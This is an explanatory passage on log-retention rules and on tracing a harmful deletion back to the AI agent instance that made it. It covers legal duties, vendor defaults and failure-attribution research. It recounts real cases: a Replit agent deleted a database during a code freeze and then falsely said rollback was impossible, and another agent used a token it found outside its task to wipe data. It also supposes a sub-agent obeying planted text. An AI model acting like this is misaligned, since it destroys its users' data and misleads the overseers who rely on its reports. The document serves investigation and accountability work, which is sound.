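Each has to keep only the logs under its control. If Dana's employer ran a high-risk system on its own machines, the employer would hold most of the logs, but if a vendor hosted the system, the vendor might hold them. Neither article seems to cover the tool company, which only supplies a service to the system, although its log may contain the best record of the deletion. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and companies that supply tools or services for the system, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The agreement could set a retention period for the tool server's log, but the article doesn't require one, and it exempts free open-source tools.

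The Act doesn't say when the six months start. The natural reading is that the period runs separately for each entry. In the March 2026 version of Sharif's log format, the period starts at the end of the session. That version recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, to leave time for audits and slow investigations. Storage cost is a poor reason to choose a shorter period, because Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would fill at most 7.2 GB in a year, before compression.

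The ten-year period in Article 18 covers the provider's technical documentation, not logs. A description of `record-cleaner` could therefore outlast every record of what A, B and C did.

### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic practices. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. Tidying a customer database is on neither list. If the three sub-agents had screened job applicants instead, they would probably have been part of a high-risk system.

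The AI Act's logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

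European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028, but many older systems will remain outside it. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first copy was sold, so a vendor that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same unchanged model in 2029 without the logging duties. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

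The amendments also let the Commission's AI Office order the operators it supervises directly to keep all the data it needs to check compliance, regardless of the six-month period. These operators include those behind AI built into very large online platforms.

### Does the Act require a log to identify the instance?

Article 12 requires logs to make the system's functioning traceable to a level appropriate to its intended purpose. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and in use. The article doesn't mention agents or running copies, so on a narrow reading it doesn't require logs to show which copy acted.

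The article prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They do not have to identify which copy of the software ran.

The draft standard *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, one of Europe's official standards bodies, supports the narrow reading. It interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to check that a system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A, B and C all ran version 12 of `record-cleaner`, so a log that didn't distinguish between them could pass that test.

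On a wider reading, a log has to identify the instance whenever the cause of a risk depends on it. If investigators can't tell whether B obeyed planted text or A misread its instructions, they haven't identified the situation that led to the damage. The same draft also gives this reading some support, because where harm could be irreversible, it requires the logs to last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. That could take much longer than six months, and a log that merges every sub-agent would make attribution difficult. However, the draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, so the loss of 4,112 customer records would count only if it led to one of those.

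The narrow reading fits the wording better. The wider reading is strongest for a system whose intended purpose involves many sub-agents working in parallel, since the required level of traceability depends on that purpose. CEN sent the draft out for comment in May 2026 and expects to publish the standard in May 2027, so the text may still change. Companies that follow the standard would be presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

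### Rules that apply whoever or whatever acted

Many older rules attach to an activity, so they apply whether a person, a script or a sub-agent carried it out.

| Rule | Who must comply | What the period covers | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities brokers and dealers | Business communications and order records | 3 years, the first 2 easily accessible |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | The same firms | Ledgers and daily trading records | 6 years, the first 2 easily accessible |
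| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Security policies and the records that the rule requires in writing | 6 years |
| PCI DSS, requirement 10.5.1 | Organisations that handle payment cards | Audit logs of the systems involved | 12 months, the latest 3 immediately available |
| OMB memorandum M-21-31 (2021) | US federal agencies | Most of the security logs it lists | 12 months in active storage, then 18 in cold storage |
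| MiFIR, Article 25 | EU investment firms | Data on orders and transactions | 5 years |

HIPAA requires systems that hold electronic health records to log activity, but it doesn't set a retention period for those logs. Its six-year period applies to required documentation, though it is often misquoted as covering all access logs. Whether activity logs count as required documentation is disputed, and many hospitals keep them for six years to be safe.

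Rule 17a-4 covers internal communications as well as messages to customers. If a broker's orchestrator told a sub-agent which shares to sell, the task text might be an internal communication that the firm has to keep for three years, although the rule was written with memos between people in mind. Since 2023 firms have been able to store records in a system that keeps an audit trail of changes, instead of one that prevents changes. The trail must include the identity of the individual who made each change, "if applicable". It is unclear what a firm should enter when a sub-agent made the change.

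EU securities rules come closer to identifying software. Under the technical standard for transaction reports that the Commission adopted in 2016, a firm whose algorithm makes an investment decision must report a designation for the algorithm that is unique to each set of code or trading strategy. The designation identifies an agent definition, so if A, B and C had been trading agents, all three could have had the same one.

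PCI DSS requires each log entry to identify the user, but that user could be a shared service account, in which case the entries for A, B and C would look alike. PCI DSS also restricts shared accounts, and those restrictions might help an investigator more than its retention period.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to log events in their IT systems but lets each firm set its own retention period based on its business and security needs. Under the AI Act, financial institutions that use high-risk AI will keep the AI system's logs as part of the documentation they already keep under financial services law.

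### AI-specific duties outside the EU

Laws elsewhere that mention AI mostly require companies to keep documents about a system, not records of its actions. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, required deployers to keep impact assessments for three years, but the legislature postponed its effective date in 2025.

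California's employment rules go further, requiring employers since October 2025 to keep for four years the data that automated decision systems use or produce. If A, B and C had screened job applicants in California, much of what they read and concluded would fall under this rule, and a log of which sub-agent assessed which applicant might too.

China requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Under its rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, a provider that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request must also keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months.

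### The pressure to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Audit entries often contain such data. The entry for the deletion might list customer numbers, and the delegation chain leads to Dana, an employee who also has rights under the GDPR.

The AI Act and the GDPR conflict less than they appear to. The AI Act's six-month retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR sets no fixed period that would shorten it, and it allows processing that another EU law requires. The right to erasure also has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. If a customer asked Dana's employer on day 50 to erase their data, the employer could therefore probably keep any evidence it needed for a claim against the tool company.

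Once the minimum retention period has passed, the employer needs its own reason under the GDPR to keep the log. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommends six months to a year for most security logs. An employer that wants to keep logs for three years should be able to explain why, which is easier for a short entry about a deletion than for a transcript full of customers' notes.

Deleting one entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain of hashes, so engineers have looked for ways to remove the personal data and keep the chain. Sharif's format replaces the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps its identifier, time and original hash but not its contents. The next entry's hash no longer matches the tombstone, but the verifier accepts the mismatch because the tombstone contains the original hash. However, anyone able to write tombstones could replace the entry for B's deletion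 with one that gives a customer's erasure request as the reason. An operator should require a second person's approval for each tombstone and keep the request that justified it.

Storing only hashes of personal data protects it weakly, because anyone with the log can test guesses. An ordinary computer can hash every seven-digit customer number in seconds. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this, and the operator can later delete that value. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* that pseudonymised data may be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people concerned. A hash that the tool company cannot link to a person could still be personal data for Dana's employer.

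Another approach is for the operator to encrypt each customer's details with a separate key and destroy that key when the customer requests erasure, leaving the unreadable text in the log. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the CNIL accepted that such methods come close to the effect of erasure but did not treat them as fully equivalent. They fail if a copy of the key survives in a backup.

An investigator loses little if the log encrypts only the fields that identify customers. After the employer destroys the customers' keys, the investigator could still see that `inst-b` deleted 4,112 records at 14:03:07 under the compliance team's grant. The investigator could no longer see whose records they were, which could matter when comparing the deletions with B's task, "customers G to P".

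### The order that made OpenAI keep its logs

A court can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in copyright cases that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against OpenAI, New York magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered chats that ChatGPT users had deleted and API content that OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements.

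OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case. The publishers wanted the logs because they might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and users who had used it that way could have deleted the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion periods for new data, but it had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged.

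If B had deleted the records in July 2025 through an OpenAI model on the ordinary API, the text in which the model requested the deletion would still have existed on day 40. But the employer probably couldn't have obtained it, because OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. For the same reason, an employer should not rely on someone else's lawsuit, or on the AI Office's new power, to preserve its evidence. Neither can preserve data that has already been deleted, either.

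### What products keep by default

Vendors publish default retention periods and sometimes change them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft raised the standard period for its Purview audit log from 90 days to 180. In the table, "yes" means a record from the day of the deletion would normally still be there on day 40.

| Product | Default period | Still there on day 40? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangSmith, a tracing service for AI applications | 14 days for basic traces | No |
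| AWS X-Ray and Google Cloud Trace, general tracing services | 30 days | No |
| Claude Code's transcripts on the user's machine | 30 days | Probably not |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's API logs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Probably not |
| AWS CloudTrail event history | 90 days | Yes |
| Microsoft Purview Audit, standard version | 180 days | Yes |
| Anthropic's hosted agent sessions | Until the customer deletes them | Yes |
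| AWS CloudWatch Logs, for general log storage | No expiry | Yes |

Traces are deleted first, although they describe the relationship between A, B and C in the most detail. The retention periods suit engineers, who rarely need to examine a request from last month.

Several default retention periods are also shorter than the law requires. CloudTrail keeps events for 90 days by default, which is less than both the AI Act's six-month minimum and the 12 months in PCI DSS, so a company subject to either has to copy the events into its own storage. Purview's default of 180 days is one to four days short of the AI Act's six months, depending on the time of year. The higher-priced version of Purview keeps records from the main Microsoft 365 services for a year.

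### Dana's employer on day 40

If the employer had run the orchestrator and sub-agents in Claude Code on its own machines, sent the traces to AWS X-Ray, and left every setting at its default, the spans for A, B and C would have expired ten days before anyone noticed the loss. Claude Code deletes old transcripts when it starts up, so the three sub-agents' transcripts would survive only if nobody had used it on that machine since day 30. The model provider would normally have deleted its copy too.

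If the sub-agents had each assumed an AWS role, CloudTrail would still list their sessions but, by default, not the deletions. The tool company's log might hold the only remaining record of the deletions, and the employer would have to ask the company or read the contract to find out how long it keeps that log.

The database may not help either. AWS lets customers restore its main database services to any moment in a recent window of up to 35 days. On day 40, the employer could recover the 4,112 records, or check which customers had closed their accounts, only if someone had chosen to keep a backup for longer.

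With different settings, the same investigation would start with far more records. If the agents had run on Anthropic's hosted service, all three transcripts would still exist. If the employer had kept spawn records and audit entries in its own storage for a year, it would have them regardless of what the vendors had deleted.

No retention law discussed here would have required that. The database held customer details, not payment card data or health records, and the clean-up wasn't a high-risk use. If the database had held card numbers, PCI DSS would have required 12 months of audit logs, though not necessarily logs that distinguished between A, B and C.

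The employer should stop its own clean-up jobs as soon as it discovers the loss, export the CloudTrail history, which has 50 days left, and ask the tool company in writing to preserve its log. If the tool company keeps logs for six weeks, the entry for 14:03:07 will expire in two days.

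## Working back from an effect to the instance that caused it

On day 40 the investigator has 4,112 missing records and whichever logs have not yet been deleted. The safer method is to start from the missing records, treat every program that could have deleted them as a candidate, and drop a candidate only when a log entry rules it out. Dana remembers asking for a clean-up, but an investigator who starts with her agents for that reason will look for signs that they did it, and may never notice that another program had the same access.

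### The procedure

1. Start with the changed resource and its own log. Establish what changed, when, under which account and in how many operations, since two deletions of 2,056 records would need two attributions.
2. Find the credential behind the change, and list every program and person able to use it at that moment.
3. Find the tool call that produced the change by matching the account, time, filter and number of records.
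4. Join the tool call to a span, using the trace and span identifiers together. If they are missing, fall back on request identifiers or record numbers.
5. Join the span to an agent instance. Follow the parent spans to one that carries an instance identifier, then follow the spawn records up to the original request.
6. Check each entry against a hash that somebody else holds, and find out whether the service that wrote it had verified the caller's identity or merely received it.
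7. Look for records that contradict the answer.
8. State the conclusion, the evidence behind it and the degree of confidence.

In step 7, two matching entries count as separate evidence only if they have separate sources. Claude Code's spans and log events can both take their trace identifier from the same `TRACEPARENT` variable, and when they do, a match between their identifiers adds no evidence. A transcript, a credential that the tool server checked, and the other company's log are stronger evidence together, because one fault is unlikely to change all three in the same way.

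Step 8 has to allow for records that don't show which instance acted. When Nian and colleagues check a log against a rule, they accept three outcomes: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record leaves the matter undecidable. Attribution needs an equivalent of "undecidable". If the evidence only narrows the cause to A, B or C, that is the correct conclusion, and recording the likeliest of the three as fact is an error even if it turns out to be right.

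### The deletion with three sets of records

| Step | Full records | No trace beyond the tool server | Only the database log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed resource | 4,112 records, 14:03:07 | The same | The same |
| Credential | The service account, plus B's own credential at the tool server | The service account | The service account |
| Tool call | Filter, count and time | Filter, count and time | Missing |
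| Span | `58b3…`, under B's call `c47d…` | `58b3…`, with no parent | Missing |
| Instance | `inst-b` | A, B and C were all running | Unknown |
| Conclusion | B | A, B or C | Something using the service account |

With full records, the investigator can go from the database to the tool server, to B's call, to B's spawn record and finally to Dana's request. The best single piece of evidence is the credential that the tool server verified, since it doesn't depend on the trace. Step 7 then means reading all three transcripts. If only B's contains the delete call, the conclusion might read:

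> Instance `inst-b`, a copy of `record-cleaner` version 12 working on Dana's request, deleted the records. Confidence is high because both companies' logs and the transcripts agree. The conclusion would be wrong if the harness had mixed up both the sub-agents' keys and their transcripts.

The middle column covers a case in which the tool server discarded `traceparent` and the employer's spans and transcripts have expired, but the spawn records survive because the employer kept them for a year. Those records rule out D, the helper that started 24 seconds after the deletion. They also rule out the orchestrator if its definition included no database tools. If no other job was using the account, the remaining candidates are A, B and C.

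The task texts might narrow this further. B was assigned customers G to P. Suppose an old backup shows that all 4,112 customers had names in that range, and assume a sub-agent strays into each of the other two parts 5% of the time. If A, B and C were equally likely beforehand, the probability that B did it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 90%. But the 5% is a guess, and an agent that deleted records instead of merging them may well have strayed from its assigned customers too. A careful investigator would write "probably B" and explain why. The employer would still have to check the work of all three, because the evidence doesn't rule out A or C.

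If only the database log is left, the investigator can't tell whether an agent was involved, because the tool company's maintenance job or an engineer with the password would have left the same entry. Dana's memory of asking for a clean-up that afternoon is some evidence, but it only suggests that her agents were working on the database around that time. The investigator can still work through the list from step 2 and rule out whoever had no access that day. The employer should also replace the credential, since it doesn't know who used it.

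### What an agent's own account is worth

Asking the agent what happened is unlikely to help much. B exited at 14:05, and a new copy of `record-cleaner` has no information about what B did. If the employer has kept B's conversation and resumes it, the model reads the transcript and writes an explanation that fits. The investigator could read the same transcript, so the answer adds little about what happened, and its account of why may be only a plausible story. A question such as "Why did you delete the records?" also encourages the model to accept that it did. A forked copy of B has the delete call in its inherited history and might accept blame for a deletion it didn't make. If planted text caused the deletion, that text is still in B's context and could also shape the answer.

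In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent's account of the incident was only partly correct. According to SFist (2025), it admitted that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". It also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but LatestLY quotes a later post in which he reports that the rollback worked.

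| Question | The agent's answer | What settled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agent delete production data? | Yes | Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
| Could anyone restore the data? | No | The rollback worked |
| Why did it happen? | It "panicked" | Nothing |

The agent's answer about the rollback was easy to check. The Stack reports that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that the chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options (Fortune, 2025). The difference hardly matters to an investigator, because the agent was as confident when it was wrong about the rollback as when it was right about the deletion.

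In his statement, Masad attributed the deletion to the "Replit agent in development" and didn't identify an instance. He presumably relied on the company's own records. This attribution was probably enough for Lemkin, who knew which project the agent was working on. The equivalent in Dana's case would be identifying `record-cleaner`.

Another confession followed in April 2026, after a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call to the hosting company, Railway, also wiped the backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, posting as lifeof_jer, writes that the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Such a list doesn't show how the agent got access. AI Incident Database's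 *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent had found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. An investigator who stopped at step 2 could have blamed whichever job the token was meant for.

An agent's account is still useful as a lead. If B says a customer's note told it to delete duplicates, the investigator can look for the note.

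### Who acted and whose mistake it was

Suppose the records establish that B made the deletion, but Dana had asked the orchestrator to merge duplicates and the orchestrator had told B to delete them. B acted, but the mistake was the orchestrator's. Researchers call the search for the mistake "failure attribution", which is a confusing name because finding the mistake is a different task from finding out which instance acted.

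Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the standard definition. A step is decisive if correcting it would have let the run succeed, and the target is the earliest such step:

`i* = min { i : correcting step i turns the failure into a success }`

Correcting either the orchestrator's instruction or B's call would have prevented the deletion. The instruction came first, so the orchestrator is responsible under this definition, although every log correctly lists B as the instance that deleted the records.

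The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, tests how well language models find that step and the agent behind it. Of its 184 logs of failed runs, 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled, and these average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team called Magentic-One and average 51.6 steps. Experts labelled each log with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The logs already name the agent behind each step, which is what Dana's employer is trying to find out.

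The table gives the percentage of logs in which each method named the right agent and the right step. The first three rows come from Liao and colleagues, whose method is called EMFA. The last two come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gave the model the correct answer to each task. An investigator often won't have that answer.

| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step |
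| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| One reading of the whole log | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| RAFFLES | 65.1 | 47.6 | 62.1 | 36.2 |
| CoLFA | 71.4 | 52.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |

A model that read the whole log did worse than chance at finding the step that caused the failure in the generated teams' logs. Later methods do much better because they narrow the search. EMFA works backwards from the visible failure, tracing the information each step took from earlier ones, and asks a model which of at most four candidate steps would have made the run succeed if corrected. CoLFA selects steps linked by handovers or repeated details and shows the model those in full, with a brief outline of the rest. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also filters the log first, reports accuracy of 72.3% in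 identifying the agent and 50.0% in identifying the step across its two subsets.

Naming the agent that caused a failure is much easier than naming the step where it went wrong, and a correct guess about the agent can be luck. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one model, reading logs from a hand-built team of agents, named the right agent 59.8% of the time and the right step 6.9% of the time. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

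Long logs are even harder. Luo and colleagues also ran tests on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, this time without giving the model the correct answers. The best accuracy was 23.6% for finding the exact step and 36.2% for guessing within five steps of it.

### How far to trust the labels

Low scores may partly reflect disagreement over the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who annotated 289 logs independently differed on the failure step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first. In the same study, models sampled several times found many of the steps that different experts had chosen. For the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators discussed uncertain cases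 until they agreed, which gives each log a single answer but can hide reasonable disagreement.

High scores can be misleading too. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always choosing the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most of the failures in that data were omissions, in which the agent gave up and the label marked the point where it stopped. Replaying runs let them confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those, choosing the last step did little better than chance.

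A deletion is one of the minority of cases that replay can confirm. Naagarajan and Streif look for the earliest change after which the correct actions can no longer reach the goal, which in Dana's case is B's delete call. Their test therefore identifies B, while the definition that Liao and colleagues use identifies the orchestrator. An employer that wants to fix the problem should look at both steps.

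To find out why B deleted the records, an investigator would have to change something and run B again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanied it. They propose restoring the agent and its surroundings to a moment before the failure, altering only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. For B, this means restoring the state just before 14:03:06 and comparing many runs that include the customer's note with many that don't. If B deletes the records far more often with the note, the note probably contributed.

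This requires a snapshot, and a snapshot can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states and continued each with a fixed program instead of a model. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number stream that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. Five identical replays of B would therefore not prove that the original B had behaved the same way.

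Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly, then injects an error. This method produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known cause.

### When only the text is left

Sometimes an investigator has no logs, only text that agents wrote, perhaps pasted into an email or a report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed implicit execution tracing for this case. It gives each agent a secret key and marks the agent's text statistically:

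1. As the model chooses each token, the software slightly raises the odds of some tokens and lowers those of others, in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the few tokens before.
2. An auditor who holds all the keys later scores every token against each agent's pattern and averages the scores over a sliding window.
3. The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch, and a lasting shift in the scores marks where another agent took over.

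In tests with teams of four to six agents, the watermarking method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that guessed from the text alone stayed below 33%. Older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74.4% to 84.2%, so much of the improvement over guessing comes from watermarking itself. The watermarks had no significant effect on the agents' scores in arithmetic and mathematics tests.

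The harder test removed every agent's name from Who&When transcripts and measured how often three methods identified the agent that caused the failure. They were right 21.5% to 24.5% of the time with the recovered names and 0% to 4.2% without them. The low baseline is unsurprising because those transcripts named nobody, so the better comparison is with the 33% to 54% that the same methods achieved on marked transcripts with the names left in.

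The method works only if the agents cooperate and somebody has kept the keys. The marks change how the model chooses tokens, so whoever runs the model has to apply them. Heavy rewriting degrades them, and the method isn't designed to resist an agent that suppresses or forges them. If all instances of `record-cleaner` shared one key, text by A, B and C would carry the same mark.

Even with separate keys, the method would not solve Dana's case, because the deletion left no text behind. If B's closing report had survived in an email to Dana, the marks might identify B as its author, but they wouldn't show that B had deleted anything. B's model also produced the delete call as text, but a filter such as `duplicate = true` is only a few tokens long, probably far too short for a statistical test.
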